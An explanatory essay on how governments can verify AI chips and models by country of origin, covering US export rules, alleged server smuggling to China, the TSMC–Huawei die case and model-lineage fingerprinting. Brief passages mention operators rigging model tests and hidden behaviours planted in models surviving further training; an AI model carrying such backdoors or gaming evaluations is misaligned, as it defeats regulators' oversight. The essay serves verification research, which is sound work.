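# Relying on the country of origin to verify AI chips and AI models across borders

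## What is verified, and who can verify it

In AI governance, verification means checking a claim about an AI chip or AI model against evidence. The claim might be that a chip is the type listed on its invoice, that it is in the country named on its export papers, or that a model comes from the developer whose name it carries. A government can check such claims itself or accept another government's checks. The obvious candidate is the origin state, the state that counts as the source of the chip or model. Accepting another government's checks saves the importing government considerable labour and reduces the expertise it needs, but it then depends on how competent the other government is and what that government was trying to find out.

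Suppose a company tells a ministry that its new data centre holds 10,000 AI accelerators of a given type and runs a foreign developer's language model. The company can produce invoices, shipping papers and an export licence from the exporting country. The ministry has perhaps two engineers, neither of whom has opened such a server. It can take the company's word, ask the chip designer, ask the exporting country's government, hire an auditor or send its engineers. Each of these parties can check a different part of the claim.

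### Chips, servers and weights

An accelerator is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which is most of what modern AI needs from a computer. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units are another. Accelerators are housed in computers called servers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, uses the Nvidia DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, as its baseline. At eight per server, the ministry's 10,000 accelerators would come in 1,250 servers, each bulky and marked with a serial number.

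A model is much less tangible. To train one, a developer feeds data through a neural network, often for months, and repeatedly adjusts its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. Anyone who has the finished weights more or less has the model. Because the weights are a file, someone can copy them, send them abroad and train them further without customs officers seeing any of it.

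The scale of the ministry's data centre matters too. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI work as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. With 10,000 accelerators, the company could run somebody else's model and could plausibly train a new one.

Governments want to know the provenance of chips and models, meaning the documented history of who made them, where, from what, and who has handled them since. An exporting government wants to know whether its chips ended up with someone it meant to exclude. A safety regulator that requires tests before release needs to know whether the model in the data centre is the one that passed them. Probing the model from outside provides only limited evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise a test and rig the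 results, and that a model's behaviour may not reveal whether its safeguards were weak from the start or someone trained them away later. A public buyer wants the hardware it paid for, free of tampering.

States may also need to verify compliance with possible AI treaties. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can agree on AI at all may depend on whether each can tell if the others comply. Their precedent is the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

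These interests belong to different governments, and a check that satisfies one of them may be nearly useless to another.

### Four questions about one data centre

It is easy to run four questions together when asking whether the company's story is true.

- **Identity:** what is the item? Is this the type of chip, or the version of the model, that the company claims?
- **Origin:** who made it, where, and from what?
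- **Location:** where is it now?
- **Use:** what is it doing, and for whom?

Export control specialists categorize checks differently. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts them into three kinds, covering the location of exported chips, the people who acquire or access them, and the purpose the chips serve. Country of origin is not one of these categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, also did not include origin among the five facts it once told exporters to establish. An archived BIS page from 2009 lists those facts as the item, its destination, its recipient, the intended use and the recipient's other activities.

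Origin is missing because American officials use it earlier, to decide whether their rules apply at all. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), the rules cover items produced in the United States, foreign items with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign items made with American technology. The ministry instead wants to use origin to decide whose account of the chips to believe.

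A criminal case from March 2026 illustrates what can happen when inspectors treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro. They allege that the men sent US-made servers through Taiwan to other countries in Southeast Asia, where the servers were put in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, which has been under US restrictions on advanced AI chips since 2022 (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, Reuters). Dummy servers allegedly stayed in the warehouse. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) draws on the indictment to describe how one of the accused and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department visit in December 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the same dummies had already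 been used for an earlier inspection. All of this is the prosecutors' account, and the company is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

If the prosecutors are right, the trick was to present evidence of the machines' identity as evidence of their location. The serial numbers on the stickers presumably matched the export papers, but the machines with those numbers were in China. Better factory records in the United States would not have helped, because the stickers were meant to match the records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. They also suggest confirming serial numbers by cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

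Of the four questions, an origin state is in a strong position to answer those about identity and origin. The firms that designed or made the chip fall under its law, so it can demand their production records. It can also ask a developer what it trained and on what data. This assumes that everyone agrees which state is the origin state, but they may not agree when engineers design a chip in one country and a factory makes it in another. A model adds a further difficulty, because the developer's government knows about the weights that the developer finished, but the ministry's company may have altered its copy since.

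The origin state knows much less about where chips are. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these add up past shipments and do not show what is on site today. The gap may narrow, because Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange signals with servers at known places. Avellar and Grunewald rate this approach highly, though it works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot locate chips in transit or storage, and smugglers can distort the timings.

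Use is the hardest of the four to verify. Before a sale, an exporter can compare the buyer's declared purpose with its known line of business, but a front company with a plausible business would pass. Avellar and Grunewald give this method their lowest rating for effectiveness. Baker and colleagues write of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used."

The origin state's records are still relevant to verifying location. An inspector in a server hall can confirm that the right chips are present only if she has a list of the chips that should be there, and that list would most likely come from the origin state.

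### Who could do the checking

Writers on verification usually distinguish between a Prover, the party that must show it is following the rules, and a Verifier, the party that checks. In the ministry's case, the company is the Prover. At least five parties could be the Verifier, if we count firms that check themselves or their customers.

The origin state has the production and export records. The destination state, where the chips are located or the model runs, has legal power over the building and can inspect it at any time, which no foreign government can do without that state's consent. However, the destination state may not have anyone who knows what to look for.

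Companies know the most. The operator knows exactly what it installed and what it runs, but it also gains the most if the ministry believes it. The chip designer knows each chip's serial number and key but can quickly lose track of the chip. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, large distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and then a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their proposed methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner.

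Private auditors could make the checks somewhat more independent of the firm being inspected. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit these auditors, largely because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, but the accreditation system does not yet exist. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

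The remaining candidate is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The agency's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspection of facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald count this among the reasons it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres on its list could miss activity elsewhere in the same way.

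### What an export licence settles

The export licence, probably the most official-looking paper in the company's folder, is a government's permission to send certain goods to certain parties for a stated purpose. Many goods don't need one. When American rules require one, the exporter classifies the item, names the parties, states the end use and applies to BIS.

Under BIS's *Part 750*, which covers licence processing in the US regulations, officials consider the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though time spent on some steps does not count. One such step is the pre-licence check, which examines whether the recipient is who it claims to be and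 whether the application is accurate. If the host government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

The resulting licence covers the items, end uses and parties in the application, sets limits on quantity and value, and generally runs for four years. BIS relies on what the applicant has told it when granting the licence, and if the applicant lied about something material, the licence is void from the day of issue. The licence in the ministry's hands therefore proves that BIS once agreed to a transaction of this description, but not that the transaction went ahead as described or that the chips are in the building now.

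Resale loosens the connection further. If the company sells half its chips to a firm in a third country, American law still applies. BIS says an item of US origin remains under US rules "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold." A re-export (shipment onward from the first country that received the item) or a transfer between two firms in the same country may need new permission. These rules need not appear on the licence. In 2014 BIS stopped printing its standard ban on unauthorised re-export on most licences, because the regulations already contained it. The delivery address also does not always determine whether a licence is required. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, which the lawyer Scott Wise summarises, confirms that the licence requirement for advanced chips extends to buyers headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, wherever those buyers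 are physically located.

Each sale also makes liability harder to establish. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know that it intends to divert chips, meaning to move them to a place, user or use that the authorisation does not allow. The companies must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. A foreign reseller is itself liable under American law, but to catch it BIS would need to see its books and perhaps its warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

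### Delegation, recognition and enforcement abroad

Governments can cooperate on these checks in different ways, which affect how much the ministry can rely on the result.

Delegation, or delegated verification, means that one state accepts another state's checks in place of its own. If the ministry delegates and the origin state reports that the 10,000 chips are genuine, the ministry treats that question as settled. The main argument for delegating is that the origin state has better access to the facts.

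Under recognition, which is narrower, a state accepts another state's certificate as good evidence on one point but still makes its own decision. American licensing has a similar arrangement. When BIS would otherwise reject an application, the State Department can ask the foreign government for an assurance that the end use will be suitable, but BIS still decides on the licence.

Harack and colleagues describe two arrangements that lie between these and direct inspection. In jurisdictional certification, an international organisation judges whether a state has written the agreed standards into its domestic law, and leaves the detailed work to that state's regulators, as happens in civil aviation, shipping and finance. In peer certification, states send experts to inspect one another. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct verification, which gives more reliable information,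 and Provers to prefer the indirect kind, which lets them keep more of their secrets. The ministry would save work by delegating, but it would see the evidence only through an intermediary.

Enforcement abroad is different because one government applies its own law to conduct on another's territory, and the other state need not have agreed to rely on anyone. JD Supra's *Export Enforcement Update* describes a US penalty over the conduct of Exyte's Chinese affiliate. BIS said the affiliate had helped bring about 13 transfers of goods to the chipmaker SMIC in Beijing between March 2021 and March 2022. The goods were fairly basic, and they came from suppliers in China and never crossed a border during the transfers. American law still applied because the goods were subject to US controls and SMIC was on a US restricted list.

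An American official who visits the ministry's data centre would do the same sort of work, checking whether the chips are where the licence allows and whether a barred party is using them. He would have no particular reason to check whether someone had tampered with the hardware, or whether the model is the one that passed the ministry's safety tests. If the ministry treats his visit, or the licence behind it, as proof on either point, it is relying on checks that nobody carried out on its behalf.

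## The country of origin of a chip

A ministry that wants to rely on a chip's country of origin has to know which country that is. An AI accelerator passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre, and the usual tests of origin give different answers. The United States largely avoids this problem by applying its export law to advanced chips wherever they are made. It can therefore demand records, although many of the records, and most of the people who understand them, are in Taiwan.

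### One accelerator from design to server

Nvidia, which has its headquarters in California, designs the H200, for example, a data-centre accelerator, and sends the design files to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints the circuits onto round slices of silicon called wafers, and each wafer is then cut into dozens of rectangular pieces called dies.

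The die needs very fast memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The leading supplier is SK Hynix of South Korea, but a memory maker's nationality is not enough to establish where its memory was made. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that SK Hynix makes about 35% of its DRAM, the type of memory chip used in HBM, in China. The company makes its HBM mainly in South Korea, but an invoice with its name on it would not prove that a particular stack was made there.

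Next, a company packages the chip by mounting the die and the memory on a common base and sealing them into one component. TSMC does this for the H200 in Taiwan. Many other chips go to an OSAT, a company that packages and tests chips after a foundry has made the wafers. A server builder then installs the finished accelerators, perhaps in the United States, Mexico or Taiwan.

The ministry's accelerator has an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry and packager, and Korean memory, and the box it arrives in may be labeled with a fourth country.

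### Three tests of origin

Customs officers need a single country of origin for each product, mainly so that they can apply tariffs. For goods made in several countries, they usually choose the country where the last substantial transformation took place, meaning the last step that turned the materials into a different product. Governments have never agreed on how to apply this test to chips. American customs rulings have often treated packaging as the decisive step, while in April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the country where the wafer was fabricated. The H200's origin is Taiwan under either approach, but a chip fabricated in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan would be Taiwanese if packaging decides its origin and American if fabrication does. Once a chip is built into a server, customs may assign the whole server to the country where it was assembled.

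A second test is based on where the chip was designed, which makes the H200 American. This test is quite useful for verification because the designer knows what the chip is supposed to do and how fast it should run. But the place of design is hard to define when a designer has its headquarters in one country, its engineers in a second and a parent company in a third. American rules are now based on more than one of these, as the November 2026 changes below show.

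The third test is based on the origin of the technology behind the chip, including the software used to design it and the machines used to make it. By this test, the H200's country of origin is also the United States. The Netherlands could make a similar claim, because TSMC's most advanced lines depend on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The American test identifies only the United States because it covers only American technology.

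The ministry would go to different offices depending on the test. Taiwan can compel TSMC to produce its manufacturing records, and the United States can compel Nvidia to produce its design records. The country where the server was assembled might know which accelerator went into which machine but have no particular knowledge of the chip. The country of origin under the customs test is the easiest to find on paper and probably the least useful, since customs officials chose that test for collecting duties. The American government distinguishes design from production in practice. In January 2026, it found that the country lacked the capacity to meet its own demand for semiconductors and depended on foreign sources (Federal Register, 2026).

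### How American law reaches chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even if an item is made entirely outside the United States, contains no American parts and never enters the country.

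1. Establish what the chip is. Data-centre accelerators above certain performance thresholds fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list.
2. Ask how the factory made it. The chip may be the "direct product" of American technology or software, which Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains as something "produced directly by the use of technology or software." It also qualifies if the plant, or equipment essential to production there, is itself such a product.
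3. Ask where the chip is going and who is involved. Friling Law's *Semiconductor Export Controls In 2026* (2026) notes that the rule applies only if the chip meets both the product conditions and the destination or end-user conditions.
4. If it does, the chip is subject to American export law. Whether the seller needs a licence is a separate question.

An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to a German company could therefore be subject to American law and still need no licence. The third step used to exclude more shipments than it does now. BIS introduced the advanced-chip version in October 2022 with China as its main target. It widened the list of destinations in January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS has since withdrawn the package that included this change, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU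 Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the advanced-chip version keeps its worldwide scope. A chip that is subject to American law remains so when it is put in a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

For advanced chips, the second step rarely rules anything out. Liu reports that TSMC and the Korean chipmakers rely heavily on equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it extremely challenging to exceed the control thresholds without American technology. This dependence also makes the legal claim enforceable, because a foundry that ignored the US government could lose access to the machines, spare parts and software it needs to stay in business. In 2025 the US government withdrew permissions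 that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send such equipment freely to their Chinese plants, and analysts worried that slow licensing could disrupt production there.

So it seems fair to call the United States the controlling state for these chips. This gives the US government a right to ask for records, but that right doesn't help if the foundry never recorded the information it needs.

### TSMC's chips in a Huawei processor

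In a case that came to light in October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator sold by the Chinese company Huawei. US rules had in effect barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020.

Press reports at the time traced the die in Huawei's product to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer and TSMC customer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo after finding that one of the chips it had made for the company matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods without a licence.

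TSMC presumably had excellent records of which process it used, how many wafers it ran and when it shipped them, but it lacked reliable information about who the chips were for. An official who checked those records could have correctly confirmed that TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, but not who they were ultimately for. A private laboratory discovered the problem by opening the finished product. As far as the public account shows, routine checks by Taiwan, where the factory stood, and the United States, whose law applied, had not found it.

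The physical evidence could establish that TSMC had made the die, but somebody then had to compare the die with TSMC's orders to identify the customer.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025. The text does not name Huawei's supplier, but it says the risk of a designer misdescribing a controlled chip "is not hypothetical."

Until then, foundries had used a warning sign known as Red Flag 19, under which a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was suspicious. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds. It also found that a customer could order a die just below the limit and have a different company package it into something much more powerful.

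BIS wanted facts that a manufacturer could check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the company that packages the chip can tell the foundry how much silicon the finished component contains. Asking the foundry to inspect the design more closely would not necessarily have helped. Contracts may forbid it from analysing a customer's confidential files, and BIS concedes that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file.

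The new rule therefore presumes that some logic chips (chips that process data) are controlled data-centre chips when a foundry or OSAT wants to export them. The presumption applies if the foundry makes the chip with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which have a raised three-dimensional structure. The exporting company must follow the licensing rules for controlled chips unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways.

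The first is to have a trusted designer. BIS named 33 approved designers when it issued the rule. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but the list also includes Taiwan's MediaTek, Japan's Sony and the Dutch company NXP. Approval lets a foundry rely on the designer's own account of a chip's performance. Nvidia still has to classify the H200 correctly, and the usual licence requirements still apply to it.

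BIS also created a category of authorised designers, which it did not vet individually in the same way. They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two American lists of generally trusted export partners. They could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. They also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The original rule made this status largely temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and its authorisation would lapse 180 days after it applied. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the foundry rule four days before that deadline, and the authorised category was still in use in November.

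The other two ways rely on a producer attestation, which is the producer's signed statement about what the chip is. A foundry may attest if it packages the chip itself and does so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. If another company packages the chip, it may attest only if it is on BIS's list of approved OSATs. The initial list had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. In either case, the producer must attest that the finished package falls below a transistor limit.

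### Counting the transistors

The limit is 30 billion transistors. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule's preamble does not give a separate figure for 2028.

Nobody actually counts the transistors. The manufacturer multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the dies in the package:

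approximated count = (density × area of die 1) + (density × area of die 2) + ...

The table uses BIS's limits and, for illustration, a foundry process that can fit 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The last three columns show whether an eligible foundry or OSAT could rebut the presumption under the January 2025 rule.

| Finished package | Approximated count | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
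|---|---:|---|---|---|
| One die of 280 mm², with or without HBM | 28 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One die of 330 mm², no HBM | 33 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| One die of 330 mm², with HBM | 33 billion | No | No | No |
| One die of 380 mm², no HBM | 38 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Two dies of 280 mm², no HBM | 56 billion | No | No | No |

The first and last rows show why the packager matters so much. The foundry may have made identical 280 mm² dies for both products. If the foundry ships them unpackaged, it cannot tell from the silicon alone whether the customer will use them one at a time or in pairs.

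A "no" in the table means that this kind of attestation cannot establish whether the chip is controlled, so the company needs a trusted designer or has to treat the chip as controlled. The chip may not be a data-centre accelerator, since large processors have other uses. The method is also cautious because it gives a die with a lot of unused space the same count as a densely filled one.

Foundries that make controlled or presumptively controlled chips for authorised designers must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name, address and contact person, the products and quantities sold, and model numbers if known. The foundry also answers a questionnaire about the customer, with questions including whether the customer appears on a US screening list, whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anybody seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" is a warning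 sign, which the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

BIS puts the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while they serve many more designers and packagers. This is sensible if the aim is to catch another case like Sophgo, but it would be less useful to the ministry. The required information concerns the designer and product lines, so a report could show that a foundry sold 20,000 units of a model without showing which 10,000 ended up in the ministry's country. A complete chip register would need more detail. The reports also go to Washington rather than the ministry, and the rule doesn't require Washington to share them.

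### What changed on 19 November 2026

The foundry rule barred designers based in China from becoming approved or authorised, but it left gaps. A foundry could still rebut the presumption on a smaller chip by packaging it or using an approved OSAT, and a Chinese company could try to place its orders through a company elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows these routes. According to the National Law Review, a foundry's or OSAT's attestation no longer rebuts the presumption if the designer is located in a country where advanced chips need an export licence, or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These countries are those in US Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand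 and Brazil, for which the same rule introduced destination licensing.

The following cases show the effect for a designer that has no other relevant ties and meets the remaining conditions for the status in question.

| Designer | May become approved | May be authorised | Low-count attestation still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquartered and located in Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Headquartered in Japan, located in Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
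| Headquartered and located in Singapore | Yes | No | No |
| Headquartered and located in China | No | No | No |

Suppose the 28-billion-transistor chip from the earlier example had a Singaporean designer that was neither approved nor authorised. On 18 November, the foundry could have rebutted the presumption with an approved OSAT's attestation to the transistor count. On 19 November, the same attestation would no longer have rebutted it, even if true. A second new provision requires a licence for controlled chips made for such a designer, whatever their destination.

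Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot qualify as authorised. The law firm expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers in particular, unless they have already been approved. Manufacturers may also face disruption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry business and the country's outsourced chip assembly and test firms, and describes the US aim as stopping Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

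The change shifts the emphasis from what the chip is to who it is for, which is a reasonable response to the Huawei case, where the customer's identity was the missing fact. But a foundry now has to trace its customers' ownership, often through company registers in countries where it has no special access. A foundry that knows the exact size of a die could still mistake a shell company with a well-hidden Chinese parent for a Japanese designer.

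### Testing before export to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also introduced a check on the chips themselves, for a much narrower group of exports. Until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced computing chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips roughly at or below the level of the H200, if the exporter meets several conditions. The chips' total processing performance (a measure of computing speed that accounts for numerical precision) must be below 21,000, and their total memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

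One condition is that an independent laboratory must review every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale, and no company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. It checks whether the chips match the exporter's description, including their processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips.

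The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so a direct shipment of accelerators from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of refusal. To qualify, accelerators made in Taiwan must first pass through the United States, which exposes certain chips to a 25 percent American import tariff. This route doesn't change their place of manufacture, but an American laboratory could examine them while they are in the country.

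Such a test can show that a chip performs as described in the licence application. It could catch an exporter that had described a faster chip as a slower one, which a paper check might miss. It is also stronger than a producer attestation in one respect, because the tester has no stake in the sale.

The laboratory need not test every chip, however. It may test a representative sample from a batch, though a small sample can easily miss a problem. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were not what the exporter claimed, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time, compared with about 95% for a sample of 300. Sampling is better at detecting a wrong specification that affects the whole batch than at detecting a few substituted chips.

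Measuring speed and memory bandwidth also wouldn't reveal who designed a chip or which factory made it. TSMC's dies for Sophgo could have passed a performance test if somebody had described their performance honestly. The test also takes place before export, so it can't show where the chips go after they arrive in China or who rents time on them. BIS tries to address part of this problem by requiring the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

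A Chinese buyer might also want a laboratory report. While BIS wants to know that the chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, the buyer wants to know that it is at least as powerful as advertised, and perhaps that nobody has added a hidden function. The laboratory's measurements could help the buyer check performance. Checking for hidden functions would mean searching for things the exporter had not declared, but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm what is in the application.

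## The country of origin of a model

Customs officers assign a country of origin to goods that pass through a port, but model weights rarely pass through one. The ministry's company can download a foreign open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) from a repository such as Hugging Face. Thousands of people in dozens of countries may download the same model within a week.

Anyone who downloads a model can alter it. They can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), merge it with another model, or quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each change produces a new file, which they can publish under a new name. A smuggler who relabels a chip leaves the die that TSMC made unchanged, whereas altering a model changes the model itself. Companies rarely record the changes they make to models they download,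 according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Model repositories often don't check what uploaders tell them, either. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, points out that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of somebody else's.

### Four tests and one hard case

Suppose a firm in country B downloads open weights from a developer in country A, trains them further on rented chips in country C, and publishes the result under its own name. At least four tests could determine the model's country of origin, and they give different results.

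People who call a model "American" or "Chinese" usually mean that its developer is headquartered in the US or China. By that test, the model comes from country B. The test is easy to apply, and it identifies a government that can demand the firm's training records. But that government has no power over the developer in country A, which probably did most of the work.

The place of training might be country C, where the firm rented its chips, or equally the country where the original developer trained the weights. If the original training took 10^25 arithmetic operations and the firm added 10^23, country C hosted about 1% of the total. Country C's government could obtain the cloud company's billing records, which would list who rented how many chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer did with them.

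A third test uses the origin of the base model, whose weights the firm started from, and gives country A. This test matters most to anyone worried about inherited flaws. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviours in models and found that some survived later training. Ordinary flaws may be less durable, but the experiments show that further training and a new publisher don't make a model independent of its base model.

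The last test is based on what the model learned from. Most large models learn from text written all over the world, so their data has no single country of origin. The firm may also have trained its model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which could come from a fourth country. It is hard to say how much imitation should count. Cisco's definition of model provenance includes formal distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's behaviour, but excludes training that merely uses text another model wrote. A government that adopted this test would have to make a similar distinction.

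| Test | Country in this case | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | B | Company registers |
| Place of training | C for the last stage, perhaps A for the rest | The cloud company and the original developer |
| Base model | A | The firm in B, or anyone who can compare the two models |
| Data or teacher model | None, or the teacher's country | Mostly the firm in B |

Nvidia has published a similar model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which it documents as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made that model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its own R1. AceReason is American if origin means the developer's headquarters, but Chinese if it means the base model or the teacher model. If the ministry asked the US government about AceReason, the government could ask Nvidia, but Nvidia may not know what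 Alibaba put into Qwen.

We know this much only because Nvidia disclosed it. A firm may have reasons not to name the base model, in which case somebody has to infer it.

### Inferring lineage from the weights

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it derives from. Researchers can look for it with fingerprinting, which compares measurable features of two models. The most direct kind of fingerprinting requires the weights of both models.

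Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models that they train separately end up with very different weights, even if the designs are the same. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the new model stays close to its parent. An analyst could check for this closeness with Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit.

1. Compare the architecture, such as the number and size of the network's layers. A match is weak evidence because many developers use similar designs.
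2. Compare the tokenizers, the components that split text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model processes. This is also weak evidence, because anyone can borrow a public tokenizer.
3. Compare the weights. The kit calculates five measures of similarity and combines them into an identity score.
4. Compare the score with those of other pairs of models. A score means little until the analyst knows how similar unrelated models tend to be.

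Other methods examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns associated with refusing a request. The method correctly matched all 76 derived models to six base families. Quantized copies were the easiest to match and merged models the hardest. Eight independently trained models showed almost no similarity to one another. The correct family was always among the six candidates, so the matching experiment doesn't show what would happen with a model from a seventh family.

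Identifying a model's exact parent is harder than identifying its family. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares how image-processing models represent the same inputs. Given a random pair of models from the same family and a random unrelated pair, its method scores the related pair higher about 92% of the time. Its score for recovering exact parents was only 0.64, and the paper describes the method as unsuitable for that purpose. Identifying the family might be enough for a government that only wants to know whether a model descends from the Qwen family, but it would not be enough for a safety regulator that has tested one particular version.

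The ministry could use these methods if its company runs an open model on its own servers. If the company instead pays to send prompts to a model on somebody else's servers, the ministry would need the developer to hand over the weights.

### Inferring lineage from answers

A tester without the weights can still send prompts to the model and study its replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for doing this.

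1. Send the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated models.
2. Record how often each model produces the same next token as the supposed parent.
3. Test statistically whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more than the unrelated models do.

The test was tried on two collections totaling more than 600 fairly small models, with at most 4 billion weights each. It detected 80–90% of the real derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real.

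*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models using only single-token replies. A tester repeatedly asks each model for one token, records how often each token comes up, and measures the distance between two models' distributions. The method correctly placed Cogito v2.1, whose developer documents that it was built on a DeepSeek model, nearest to three DeepSeek models.

It also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own in-house model, was 0.141 away from a version of Qwen, almost the same as the median distance between two copies of the same model (0.140). A result like this might lead a regulator to ask for the training records, though it doesn't prove that Writer is serving Qwen, and open licences often allow a company to do so anyway.

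Two other results from the same study suggest caution. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, which Nvidia says derives from Meta's Llama, was closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. *One Token Is Enough* attributes this to heavy training after the base model was complete. Two companies' copies of the same model should also have been identical, but ten of 34 such pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. One of the companies may have quantized its copy or changed some settings. A ministry that relied on such a test could accuse a supplier of swapping the model when the supplier had only compressed it.

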